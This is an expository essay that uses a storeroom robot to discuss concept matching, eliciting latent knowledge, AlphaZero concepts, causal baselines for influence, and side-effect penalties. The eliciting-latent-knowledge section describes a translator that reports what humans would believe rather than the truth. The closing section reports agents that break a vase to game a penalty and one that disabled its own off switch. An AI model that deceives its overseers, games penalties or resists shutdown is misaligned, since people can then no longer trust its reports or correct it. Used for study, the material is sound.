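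If the manager and his robot agreed about which crates are most similar, that would help him guess which ones it will treat alike. But even if they agreed completely, they could draw the line between "leave" and "move" in different places. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to the hypothesis on the related ground that similarity between networks does not establish what their representations are about.

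Convergence may also be stronger in perception than in decisions. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) finds that the similarity between language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters is concentrated in the layers that process the input. Untrained models were more alike (a CKA score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so some of the similarity must come from shared design. The paper compares the concentration in the input layers to mammals, whose early visual processing is similar across species while their planning and movement differ greatly. If robots follow the same pattern, the manager may have the same concepts of edges and colours as his robot, but not the categories it acts on.

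Most of these networks learned from pictures and text that people produced, so their similarity to one another is weak evidence about a robot that learned alone with unfamiliar sensors.

### Matching the states of two models

Even when people and robots share concepts, somebody has to work out which of the robot's states corresponds to which human one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a way to match the states of two small models. The paper deals with agents that replace their own ontologies. Suppose an agent's goal is to maintain a certain temperature, which its programmer has defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it no longer has a definite goal. The same method could, in principle, match a manager's model with a robot's.

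Each model has a finite number of hidden states. For every action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from one state to another. A second table gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The method looks for a map φ from the new model's states to the old model's, and a map back, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. Either map can match one state to several states in the other model, with a probability for each.

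With good maps, each model can stand in for the other. Someone could take a state in the new model, translate it into the old one, predict the result of an action there, and translate that result back. The answer should match the new model's own prediction:

T₁ˣ ≈ φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ

Here T₀ˣ belongs to the old model and T₁ˣ to the new one, and the calculation runs from right to left. The mapping should also work in the other direction, and matching states should produce similar sensor readings. A program starts with random maps and adjusts them to minimise the total mismatch.

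In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations and then discovers there are five. It can move left or right, and can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. After ten runs, the program's best map was as follows.

| Location in the new model | Matching location in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
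| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

If the agent's goal was to stand at the right end, the map preserves it exactly. If the goal was to stand at the old location 2, the new location 2 fully satisfies it and the new location 3 about half satisfies it. More computation wouldn't remove this ambiguity, because the middle of a five-part corridor has no exact counterpart in a four-part one. A change of ontology can therefore keep only some of a model's concepts intact.

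de Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large ontologies. It also requires both models as explicit tables, and the manager has no such table for himself or his robot. The method ignores what anyone calls the states, and relies on both models having the same sensors and actions to match them up. How to proceed when the sensors change is one of the questions left open, and it is the question that matters for a robot that senses nitrates.

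### A translator that repeats what people believe

The manager might instead train a translator, a second network that receives the robot's internal activity and answers questions in ordinary language. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) point out in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that people can train the translator only on questions they can answer themselves, so it may learn to give the answers a human would believe instead of answers based on the information in the robot's network.

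Suppose the robot can tell from vibrations in its arm that a shelf is about to collapse, though the shelf looks fine on camera. The manager has trained a translator on thousands of earlier cases in which he knew whether a shelf was safe. The translator may have learned to work out from the robot's activity whether a shelf is safe, or it may have learned to predict what the manager would conclude from the camera images and repeat that. Both methods would have given correct answers throughout training, because the manager's own conclusions were correct. For this shelf, the first method gives the answer "unsafe" and the second gives "safe".

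The danger of training a translator to predict the manager's opinion, instead of an honest one, is greater when the robot's concepts don't match the manager's. If part of the robot's activity stood for "the shelf is safe", an honest translator could read it directly. If the robot represents only patterns of vibration, an honest translator has to learn how these patterns relate to the human idea of safety, and that relationship may be complicated. A translator that predicts the manager's opinion mainly needs to learn how he judges shelves, and training could favour it if that is easier.

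He could add cases in which a shelf looked safe to him but later collapsed. These would rule out a translator that repeats his first impression, but not one that predicts what he would believe after a thorough inspection. Where no inspection can reveal the truth, he has no correct answers to distinguish that translator from one that reports the truth. De Blanc's method of matching the states of two models avoids this problem because it does not use people's answers, but it works only if someone can write out both models.

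### Teaching a machine's concepts to grandmasters

People can also learn new concepts instead of translating them into old ones. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to play chess better than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

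AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers compared the line of play it preferred in a position with lines it had considered and judged to be worse. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activations such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a worse one. Each side is a weighted sum of activations, as in a linear probe, with the entries of v as the weights. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Many directions might meet these conditions, so they chose one with small entries, most of them preferably zero.

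This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and some that applied to only one position. The researchers tested whether each candidate could help an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero choose the stronger version's moves in new positions, and this removed 97.6% of them. They then compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games, and kept only the concepts that they could reconstruct better from the network's activity on AlphaZero's positions than on the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

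The grandmasters received no names or definitions for the concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying the analysis | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
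|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Judging from the percentages and puzzle totals, the group improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. On one concept, improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, a grandmaster went from none correct out of four to two. In one of the training puzzles for this concept, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreats. The pawn's new position makes a later queen sacrifice work. On another concept, valuing space over material, a grandmaster solved a puzzle at the start but failed a later one.

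All four grandmasters studied positions chosen for their concepts, so the experiment can't show how much they would have gained from AlphaZero's analysis of unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues did compare the two for the student networks, and unrelated positions helped much less. The puzzles may also have varied in difficulty. The scores may understate what the grandmasters learned, though, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

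The experiment is still encouraging because it suggests that people can learn a machine's concept from examples even if nobody can define it. But these concepts were probably at the minor end of Brodaric's spectrum. They often combined familiar chess ideas in unfamiliar ways, and the grandmasters shared AlphaZero's board, pieces, rules and aim. The researchers had also selected concepts that another network could learn, so the results give little evidence about whether people could learn the ones they rejected.

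*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes creating new words for concepts that people and machines don't yet share. Researchers can add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it, until using the word has a particular effect, such as changing the length of the model's answers. People can then use the word to refer to something in the model and control it, though they may still not understand what it is.

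The storeroom manager could do something similar with a robot that has no language. He could find a direction in its activations that affects its behaviour, call it "blick", and install a lamp that lights up whenever activity in that direction is high. After watching the lamp for a few weeks, he might be able to tell which places are blick without knowing how he does it. If blick places were the ones with nitrate in the air, he would never learn to recognise them by sight, but he could buy a nitrate detector. If blick depended on the robot's current goal, as it might for Borgo's third robot, he would still need the lamp to tell which places were blick.

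## What would count as uninfluenced behaviour?

The storeroom manager may also want to know how much the people around his robot affect it. If the robot drives slowly past a worker, he can say that she slowed it down only if he has some idea how fast it would otherwise have gone. But "otherwise" could mean if she had been in another aisle, if a stack of crates had been in her place, or if the robot had never encountered a person, and its speed may be different in each case.

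### Borgo's account of influence

Roboticists usually take "interaction" to imply that at least one side has a purpose and that each side responds to the other. Borgo finds this too restrictive. He starts from physics and engineering, where things interact if they influence each other's behaviour. In his example of a book lying on a table, the presence of one influences the behaviour of the other. But physical laws alone don't describe some interactions, such as when people notice an approaching car and step aside, or join a queue at an office.

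In the sentence that puzzled Brodaric, Borgo called for a fixed "non-influenced behavior" against which to judge actual behaviour. The published paper omits that sentence. In it, Borgo writes only that nobody has developed a suitable framework for interaction beyond physical laws, and that without one we can't establish how, or to what extent, one object influences another's behaviour. The problem remains, because establishing the extent of an influence still requires a comparison.

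Borgo (2019), in *An Ontological View of Components and Interactions in Behaviorally Adaptive Systems*, defines interactivity as an event in which one entity's behaviour affects the behaviour of others. The entities don't need goals or intentions, and the effect needn't occur at every moment, so an observer has to consider the whole period. He uses the term interactability for the relationship that makes such an event possible. For example, a joint between two manufactured parts means that moving one constrains the other.

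Borgo sorts these relationships into five types, depending on whether they connect physical objects, designed parts, agents and tools, agents of similar kinds, or agents of different kinds. The relationship between a robot and a worker is of the last type. Each may classify things that the other doesn't perceive, and one may not recognise the other as an agent.

Influence can also be one-way. A chair within reach can affect a person who is aware that she could sit on it, but she doesn't affect the chair until she touches it. So the manager has to ask separately how the worker influences the robot and how the robot influences the worker.

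These distinctions help describe who affects whom, but they all rely on the word "affects", and Borgo doesn't say what the affected behaviour should differ from.

### Why physics has a baseline

According to Newton's first law, a body stays at rest or keeps moving at the same speed in a straight line unless a force acts on it. His second law describes how forces change this motion. Maudlin, in *Causation, Counterfactuals, and the Third Factor*, calls laws quasi-Newtonian if they similarly divide into inertial laws, which describe what happens when nothing interferes, and laws of deviation, which describe what happens when something does.

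If a particle suddenly starts to move, a Newtonian physicist looks for a force. Maudlin points out that without Newton's first law, the law of inertia, it wouldn't be clear that anything had caused the movement, because particles might naturally move in jerks, stopping for a while and then carrying on.

Borgo's example of a book resting on a table shows that physics can offer more than one comparison. If no forces acted on the book, it would stay where it was, just as it does on the table. If somebody removed only the table, the book would fall. The table therefore seems to make no difference in the first comparison and a large difference in the second. This doesn't trouble physicists, because they can calculate each force separately and work out how the book would move without any one of them.

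Even a body's natural motion depends on the theory used to describe it. *Causation as Folk Science* notes that gravity is not a force in Einstein's general relativity. In Newton's theory, gravity pulls a falling book away from its natural motion, whereas in Einstein's the falling book is moving naturally, and a table pushes a book resting on it away from its natural path.

A robot has no obvious equivalent of motion without forces. Its policy gives an action for each history of observations, and no observation counts as having no influence. For example, the robot has learned how to respond to a picture of an empty aisle, just as it has to a picture of a worker.

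Maudlin uses the Game of Life as an example of a world without inertial laws. Each square on a grid is either occupied or empty, and its next state depends on its present state and those of its eight neighbours. One rule is that a square with no occupied neighbours will be empty at the next moment. We could say that a lone occupied square naturally disappears when nothing acts on it, or that the emptiness around it makes it disappear. The rules give no reason to prefer either description, because they cover all 512 possible patterns of nine squares without classing any of them as undisturbed.

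The manager could try to remove outside influences by disconnecting the robot's sensors. But the robot might stop because its makers programmed it to stop when a camera fails, or turn in circles because its network had never received a blank image. Neither response would show him how the robot behaves when left to itself. The robot would also keep everything it had already learned from people.

### Facts and choices

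Philosophers who study causation use "default" for what we may assume happens unless we have a reason to think otherwise. Maudlin thinks people like to divide the world into default behaviour and interference, even where the basic laws don't, because this makes prediction easier. We expect a computer to carry on with its program until someone presses a key. We expect a living body to stay alive, so coroners look for a cause of death, although it might make as much sense to ask which causes kept the person alive each day.

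The manager can treat his robot similarly. If it is delivering crates, he can take the delivery as its default behaviour and a worker who gets in the way as interference. But the default depends on which program is running, as Maudlin says of computers. If the robot's task is to hand tools to workers, a worker who holds out her hand isn't interfering, and the robot's normal behaviour would make little sense without her.

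The default can also depend on where the observer draws the boundary of a system. Maudlin discusses a case from Michael McDermott in which someone catches a cricket ball flying towards a brick wall with a window behind it. Most people first say the catcher didn't prevent the ball from hitting the window, because the wall would have stopped it. McDermott then asks whether the catcher or the wall kept the ball away, and most people credit the catcher.

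Maudlin thinks both answers are legitimate. If we count the window and the wall together as a protected window, the ball never threatened it. If we count them separately, the ball threatened the window and the catcher stopped it. Either way, we agree about what would have happened without the catcher, the wall or both.

A robot with a speed limiter raises the same question. Suppose the limiter holds the robot to walking pace in a certain aisle, and the robot's network would also choose that pace whenever it detected a worker there. If the manager counts the limiter as part of the robot, slow driving is its default in that aisle and the worker doesn't change its behaviour. If he counts only the network, she does change it, though the wheels turn at the same speed either way.

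In *Processes, Pre-emption and Further Problems*, Hüttemann (2018) defends a less flexible view of defaults. He argues that we can fully account for both quasi-inertial processes and the interferences that disturb them in scientific terms. A default would then be a fact about the system. This seems plausible for a rolling wheel. For a learned policy, though, researchers would first have to find something in how the network works that separates undisturbed behaviour from interference, and there may be no such thing.

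Experiments suggest that people rely on something besides such facts. In a story described in *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009), a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. The department lets administrative assistants take them but expects professors to buy their own. In practice, both groups usually take them. One day an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and the receptionist later has none left to write down an important message. People rated how much they agreed that each person caused the problem, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant.

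The problem depended on both people in the same way, and both did what people in their positions typically do, but only the professor broke a rule. Hitchcock and Knobe conclude that when people look for a cause, they imagine replacing something abnormal with something more normal. "Normal" can mean usual, permitted or, for a machine, working properly, and Hitchcock and Knobe think people combine these into a single judgement.

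They also argue that this way of thinking is sensible because it directs attention to things worth changing. A student who fails a test could truthfully say that she wouldn't have failed if a lion had eaten her teacher, but it's more useful for her to consider that she might have passed if she had drunk less the night before.

*Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) separates the facts from the choices in a formal model. Equations describe how each variable depends on the others, and anyone could in principle test them by intervening. A ranking of possible situations, written s ⪰ s′ when s is at least as normal as s′, represents people's views about what is normal. Under the paper's definition, an alternative situation can show that something was a cause only if that situation is at least as normal as what actually happened.

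Suppose P is 1 if a worker is in the aisle and 0 if not, and S is 1 if the robot slows down and 0 if not. The equation is S = P. The worker is in the aisle and the robot is slow, so (P, S) is actually (1, 1). The alternative is (0, 0), an empty aisle and a fast robot. If the manager doesn't allow people in the aisle, (0, 0) is more normal and the worker counts as a cause of the slowing. If the aisle is nearly always busy, (1, 1) may be more normal, and then she doesn't count as a cause, even though the robot would have driven faster without her.

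That could be reasonable if the manager wants to know whom to blame for a late delivery. It would be a bad way to find out whether the robot responds to people, because the equation is the same in both storerooms.

How the robot behaves in two fully described situations is a fact about the robot, but the observer chooses which of the two to call uninfluenced. Some choices of default are still better than others. Halpern and Hitchcock say that people can defend and criticise defaults on rational grounds, as a lawyer would have to when arguing about who caused some harm. The manager should be able to say what he wants to find out and why his comparison would tell him.

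### The influence of people who aren't there

A robot in an empty aisle is free from present influence, which comes from someone who is there now, but it can still be under two other kinds of human influence. Formative influence is the effect of its design, training and past encounters on its policy. Anticipated influence comes from expecting someone.

Suppose the robot slows down at a blind corner in a storeroom because workers often step out there. Today the storeroom is closed and nobody is inside, but the robot still slows down. No worker is influencing it now, but it might have taken the corner at full speed if it had never met any workers.

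Borgo thinks an agent's history of interactions shapes the categories it needs, so he makes formative influence part of a robot's ontology. His definition of interactivity can include this influence if the period is long enough to cover those earlier encounters. Anticipated influence fits the definition less well, because a worker who is expected but never arrives has no behaviour that could affect the robot, so there is no event between them.

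Formative and anticipated influence often occur together, because experience teaches a robot what to expect, but one can occur without the other. The robot may slow down at the corner because it predicts that someone might be there, or it may do so out of acquired habit, without predicting anything. To help find out which, the manager could lock the aisle in a way that the robot has learned to associate with empty aisles. If the robot immediately takes the corner faster, its slowness probably depended on an expectation. If it still slows down, that is some evidence of a habit, though it may just have failed to connect the lock with the corner.

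He can remove the worker in a minute, but the robot's behaviour would still depend on its history. If he reset the network to its state before training, the robot couldn't drive. Even a robot that had never encountered a person would be working among shelves, crates and aisles that people had arranged for their own use.

### Six baselines for one robot

Suppose a worker walks along the aisle and the robot drives behind her at 0.4 metres per second. The manager considers six baselines. The speeds in the table are invented, but they show how much can depend on which baseline he chooses.

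| Baseline | Speed (metres per second) | How much the worker seems to slow the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The aisle is empty | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| The worker stands still | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| A stack of crates stands in her place | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The robot's average over the past month | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Its behaviour before it first met people | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Its designed behaviour near people | 0.4 | 0 |

An **empty aisle** is the natural choice if he wants to know what difference the worker's presence makes now. He needs to keep everyone out himself and leave the lights on. If he only asks what would have happened without her, the answer could mislead him. Had another worker been waiting to use the aisle, the robot would have been just as slow, and she would seem to have no influence. Philosophers know this problem from the story of an assassin whose backup would have poisoned the victim anyway. Waiting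 until the aisle happens to be empty could also mislead him, because that may only happen at night, when the robot drives slowly in the dark.

Even when no one is there, the robot may still expect someone. Absence can also affect behaviour directly. If the robot normally hands crates to a worker, it may stop and wait when she isn't there. This waiting is hardly uninfluenced, since the robot would have no reason to wait if it had never worked with her.

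Asking her to **stand still** shows only what her movements add to the effect of her presence. This is useful because a worker and a robot often respond to each other. When they meet in a narrow aisle, she may step left because the robot turned right, and the robot may then turn again because she stepped left. If she follows a fixed script, the manager knows that her movements aren't responses to the robot. Halpern and Hitchcock avoid this complication by considering only models without feedback.

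But presence alone can be a strong influence. Borgo's table influences the book without doing anything. A delivery robot designed to give way may wait indefinitely for a pedestrian who stands still, yet drive on as soon as she walks past. The robot may also treat a person's standing still in an aisle as a signal, such as a request for attention.

Comparing the worker with a **stack of crates** of about her size would help to show whether the robot treats her differently from any other obstacle. In the table, the robot slows by 0.2 when an obstacle of her size is put in an empty aisle, by another 0.1 when a motionless person replaces the obstacle, and by another 0.1 when the person moves. The total is the 0.4 that the manager finds when he compares her with an empty aisle. However, the size of each reduction depends on the order of the changes, because a moving stack of crates might have slowed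 the robot just as much as a moving person.

This baseline also requires him to know something about the robot's ontology. A robot that relies on its camera may classify a dressed mannequin as a person, while one that relies on heat may classify it as furniture. For Borgo's robot that sorts the world by chemical substance, a stack of crates would be a poor substitute for a worker if one of the crates leaked fertiliser. A good substitute has to match the worker in everything that affects the robot except the property he wants to study. To find one, he first has to work out which properties affect the robot.

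The **average** speed is the easiest to calculate, and shows whether the robot is behaving unusually, but it is a poor guide to people's influence because it already includes that influence. Suppose workers have been walking in the aisle 90% of the time. The average is then 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.44, which is close to the robot's speed of 0.4 when a worker is present, so the worker seems to make almost no difference. The more constantly people affect the robot, the less of their effect the manager will see. An average can also describe something that the robot never does. If it passes a worker equally often on the left and right, its average path runs through the place where she is.

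The robot's **behaviour before it first met people** seems the best baseline for including formative influence. Halpern and Hitchcock mention the similar idea of taking a system's state at some starting time as its default. But the robot has also changed for other reasons since it first met people. If it has slowed from 1.2 to 0.8 metres per second in empty aisles, the cause could be meeting people, hitting several shelves or worn wheels.

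A better comparison would be a second robot of the same model that had spent just as long in a similar storeroom without people. Because two robots can learn differently by chance, the manager would need several of each. Most robots also have no period before human influence, since people chose their bodies, rewards and often training data. A self-taught robot might have had one, but there may be no record of how it behaved then.

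Its **designed behaviour**, which Hitchcock and Knobe call a norm of proper functioning, lets the manager check whether the robot is doing what it is supposed to do. But it gives strange results as a baseline for measuring influence. If the designers specified 0.4 metres per second near people, the worker has no influence on a robot that obeys the specification exactly. Likewise, the pedestrian in Borgo's opening example doesn't influence the delivery robot that stops for her, while a robot that failed to notice her and drove on would depart from its baseline.

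The manager could instead use the speed that the designers specified for an empty aisle. That would avoid the result that she has no influence, but any difference from that speed might come from a worn wheel or a programming error instead of from her. For a robot with a learned policy, the designers may have specified only a reward, not a speed for each aisle. And if nobody designed the robot's behaviour, as Borgo imagines, there is no specification to use.

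## How is influence measured once a baseline is chosen?

If the storeroom manager takes the empty aisle as his baseline, a worker's influence on the robot is the difference between what it does when she is there and what it would do if the aisle were empty. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) uses notation that goes back to Neyman in 1923, writing Y(1) for the outcome with a treatment and Y(0) for the outcome without it. Both are potential outcomes, although only one happens. Here the treatment is the worker's presence during one of the robot's trips along the aisle, and Y is 1 if the robot stops and 0 if it doesn't. Her influence on that trip is Y(1) − Y(0).

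The manager can't observe this difference on any one trip, because she is either in the aisle or not. As *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2017) notes, half of the potential outcomes are always missing. But he can estimate the average difference by tossing a coin before each trip to decide whether she will be there. If the robot stops on 45 of 50 trips with her and 5 of 50 without her, her average influence is about 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Without the coin, she might use the aisle mainly at busy times, when the robot stops more often anyway.

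### When robots react to one another

This estimate relies on the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), which has two parts. The first is that the treatment has only one version. "A worker in the aisle" has several, since she may walk or stand still, so the manager has to say which he means. The second, called no interference, is that the outcome for one unit doesn't depend on the treatment of another. Infectious diseases are a standard exception, because one person's vaccination affects a neighbour's chance of falling ill.

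Robots that react to each other are another exception. Suppose the manager has ten robots and sends workers into the aisles of five. Those five robots stop, and some of the others queue behind them. If the robots with workers in their aisles arrive six minutes late on average and the others five minutes late, the workers seem to delay a robot by only one minute. But with no workers anywhere, all ten robots might have been on time.

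A single robot can cause the same problem if it keeps learning. If meeting a worker on Monday teaches it to slow down in that aisle, it will also be slow there on Tuesday's trips without her, and the manager will underestimate her influence. He can avoid this by switching off learning during the test. To include what the robot has learned from people, he needs to compare robots with different histories instead of separate trips by one robot.

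*Imputation-based randomization tests for randomized experiments with interference* (2024) explains that, in the most general case, when each of N units may or may not receive a treatment, every unit can have 2^N different outcomes. For ten robots, that is 1,024 outcomes per robot, far too many to test. Researchers therefore use an exposure mapping, a rule for which facts about the other units matter. They may assume that units interfere only within the same group or within a certain distance.

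The manager might adopt the rule that only two facts matter to a robot: whether there is a worker in its own aisle (d), and whether another robot is blocking its way (z). He then has four outcomes to estimate. Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) is the direct effect of a worker, Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) is the effect of interference, and Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) is the total effect of both. These estimates will be wrong if the rule omits something important, such as robots changing their routes when warned by a robot several aisles away. *Learning and Testing Exposure Mappings of Interference using Graph Convolutional Autoencoder* (2026) covers how to learn such a rule from data and test it, so that researchers depend less on guessing it correctly.

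### One person, three answers

Suppose the manager has only one robot, which isn't learning, and has measured how often it stops. These figures are invented, but they show how much the baseline matters even when everyone agrees about the robot's behaviour.

| In the aisle | Share of trips | Chance of stopping | Influence compared with empty aisle | Influence compared with crate | Influence compared with average |
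|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 30% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| A crate | 20% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Nothing | 50% | 0.1 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.36 |

The average chance of stopping is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.46. The person's influence is therefore 0.8, 0.2 or 0.44, depending on the baseline.

The first two answers are consistent, since a crate alone would account for 0.6 of the 0.8. The third is different because the influences in the last column always add up to zero when weighted by how often each situation occurs. If people make the robot stop more often than average, something else must make it stop less often. Here, an empty aisle does so, with an influence of −0.36.

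Like the robot's average speed, the third answer shrinks when people use the aisle more often, even if the robot responds to them exactly as before.

### Comparing an action with its alternatives

The average baseline appears in a measure that Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) developed in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted groups of agents to learn to cooperate, so they gave each influential agent an extra reward whenever its action changed what another agent was likely to do. To apply their measure in the storeroom, suppose that the worker decides what will be in the aisle. Let w be what she does, and let p(a | w) be the probability that the robot responds with action a. Her influence is

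Σ p(a | w) × log₂( p(a | w) / p̄(a) )

where the sum covers all the robot's possible actions. The baseline is p̄(a), the average probability of a over everything the worker might have done, weighted by how likely she was to do it. This kind of comparison between two sets of probabilities is known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and with logarithms to base 2 it comes out in bits.

If the worker steps into the aisle, her influence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.46) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.54), or about 0.63 bits. Leaving a crate there gives 0.17 bits, and keeping the aisle clear gives 0.44 bits. Keeping it clear counts as more influential than leaving a crate because a stopping chance of 0.1 is further from the average of 0.46 than 0.7 is. The measure is never negative, so it doesn't show whether she made the robot more or less likely to stop.

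Counting inaction as influence makes sense in the games that Jaques and colleagues used. In one, agents collect apples, and an agent trained to be influential learned to move only when it was going after an apple. Another agent could infer from its movement that there was an apple out of view, and from its stillness that there wasn't.

Jaques and colleagues describe the average as the other agent's policy "if it did not consider agent k", the influencer. That is doubtful as a description of uninfluenced behaviour. A robot that took no notice of the worker might never stop, whereas 0.46 is an average of responses to things she might do. It is better to think of it as the best forecast available to somebody who doesn't know what she has done. If we average the influence over all three of her actions, weighted by how often she chooses them, we get the amount that knowing her action tells us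 about the robot's action. Here it is about 0.44 bits. (It is a coincidence that this matches the 0.44 in the table, which is a difference between probabilities.)

If the manager has a copy of the robot's network, he can give it the same memory and camera image twice, once with the worker and once with her edited out, and compare the results. This gives him both potential outcomes, provided that the network responds to the edited image as it would to a real one. That is a big advantage over a medical trial, where nobody can give the same patient both treatments at the same moment. Jaques and colleagues could do something similar because they had stored everything that their agents' networks received. When they had no access to another agent's network, they trained a model to predict that agent's actions, so the result was only as good as the model.

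The copied network also shows only the robot's immediate response. In the simplest version of the measure, the influencer must act first, so influence runs in only one direction. Jaques and colleagues also measured how an action affects the other agent's next action, which allows each agent to influence the other over time.

### Predicting the robot from its own past

Often the manager will have only a record of what the worker and the robot did. Transfer entropy, which Schreiber introduced in *Measuring Information Transfer* in 2000, is a way of looking for influence in such a record. *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) gives its simplest form:

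T(worker → robot) = H(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ) − H(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ, Yₜ)

X is what the robot does and Y is what the worker does. The first H is how uncertain we are about the robot's next action if we know only its last one, and the second is how uncertain we are if we also know the worker's last action. The baseline is therefore a prediction of the robot's next action from its own last action.

If the contents of the aisle change at random from trip to trip, the robot's last action doesn't help predict its next. With an average stopping chance of 0.46, the uncertainty about the next action is 0.995 bits. Knowing what the worker has done reduces this to 0.551 bits, so the transfer entropy is 0.44 bits, which here equals the average of the social influence measure.

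The two measures can differ when the robot's past already predicts its behaviour. Suppose that the worker crosses the aisle every other minute and the robot always stops for her. The robot's record then alternates between stopping and driving, so its next action can be predicted perfectly without any data about her. The transfer entropy is zero, yet the stops would disappear if she stayed away. Schreiber reports a similar result for two cells in a simulated lattice that had settled into a repeating pattern. An ordinary measure of shared information gave 1 bit, while transfer entropy gave zero, which he considered correct because the cells were no longer exchanging anything. But the manager wants to know what would happen without the worker, and he can't learn that from the record if her habits never vary.

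Transfer entropy can also be positive when there is no influence. Schreiber applied it to a sleeping patient's heart rate and breathing, and found more information flowing from heart rate to breathing than the other way. He noted that both might have been responding to a common trigger. Likewise, a bell might bring workers into the aisle and, a minute later, make the robot slow down. If the manager knows about the bell, he can include it in both terms of the formula, but he can't include a trigger that nobody has recorded. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) therefore calls transfer entropy a measure of observed conditional correlation, not of direct effect.

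*Information Flows?* (2015) argues that transfer entropy doesn't measure a flow of information, because it can attribute to one source an influence that comes from two sources together. For example, suppose the robot switches between driving and waiting whenever the worker waves, and she waves at random half the time. Neither her wave nor the robot's last action alone helps to predict its next action, but together they determine it. Transfer entropy from the worker to the robot is then 1 bit, although the next action depends just as much on the robot's last action.

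Transfer entropy can still help the manager decide what to test. The manager can calculate it separately in each direction, which is useful when the worker and the robot are reacting to each other. Interventions can then check the stronger results.

### The same problem in reverse

Researchers who try to stop machines from doing accidental damage have also had to choose baselines. In their work, the direction of influence is reversed: the agent is the influence, and its surroundings are what it changes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that has to carry a box across a room, preferably without breaking any vases. Nobody can list everything it shouldn't break, so they subtract a general penalty from its reward:

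task reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state)

Here d measures how different the two states are, and β sets how much the difference matters. They compared three baselines:

- The starting state is how things were when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is how things would be now if the agent had done nothing all along.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is how things would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced it in *Conservative Agency*.

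Krakovna and colleagues tested them in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the sushi. The starting-state baseline counts eaten sushi as a change, and with this baseline the agent took the dish off the belt under two of the three ways of measuring change.

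In another gridworld, the agent gets 50 points for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it breaks. In the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so the agent can be penalised at every step that the vase stays intact. With five of the eight versions of the penalty, the agent collected its points and then put the vase back on the belt to break. With the stepwise baseline, the agent made neither mistake.

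Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in similar tests. Their starting-state agent stopped a pallet from reaching a person, and their inaction agent put the vase back. They measure change by asking how well the agent could still pursue various other goals:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

where Qᵢ is how well the agent could do at goal i after taking an action in state s. The action "nothing" is the baseline.

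But a comparison after a single step misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later. Both groups therefore simulate what would follow the action and what would follow doing nothing, and compare the two futures. Without such a simulation, Turner and colleagues' agent disabled its own off switch, because the shutdown would have come one step after the comparison.

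Doing nothing may also be a bad standard. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash and any coffee in it would spill anyway, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling the coffee. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline, the agent gets the penalty for this when it opens the door, so it has no reason to close it afterwards. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the field needs a new baseline. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps a baseline action, which somebody still has to choose, and instead adjusts the weight of the penalty during use to limit how often bad outcomes occur.

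The manager can also use these baselines in reverse, to measure a worker's influence on the robot. Suppose that she arrives at nine, leaves a crate in the aisle at ten and walks past the robot at eleven. If he compares the robot at eleven with the robot at nine, he will count its battery running down as her influence. If he uses the inaction baseline, which is how the robot would be behaving had she done nothing since nine, he will include the effect of the crate. The stepwise baseline leaves the crate in the aisle and removes only her walk. It is the right one for finding out why the robot stopped at eleven, but the inaction baseline is better for finding out how she affected the robot over the whole morning.

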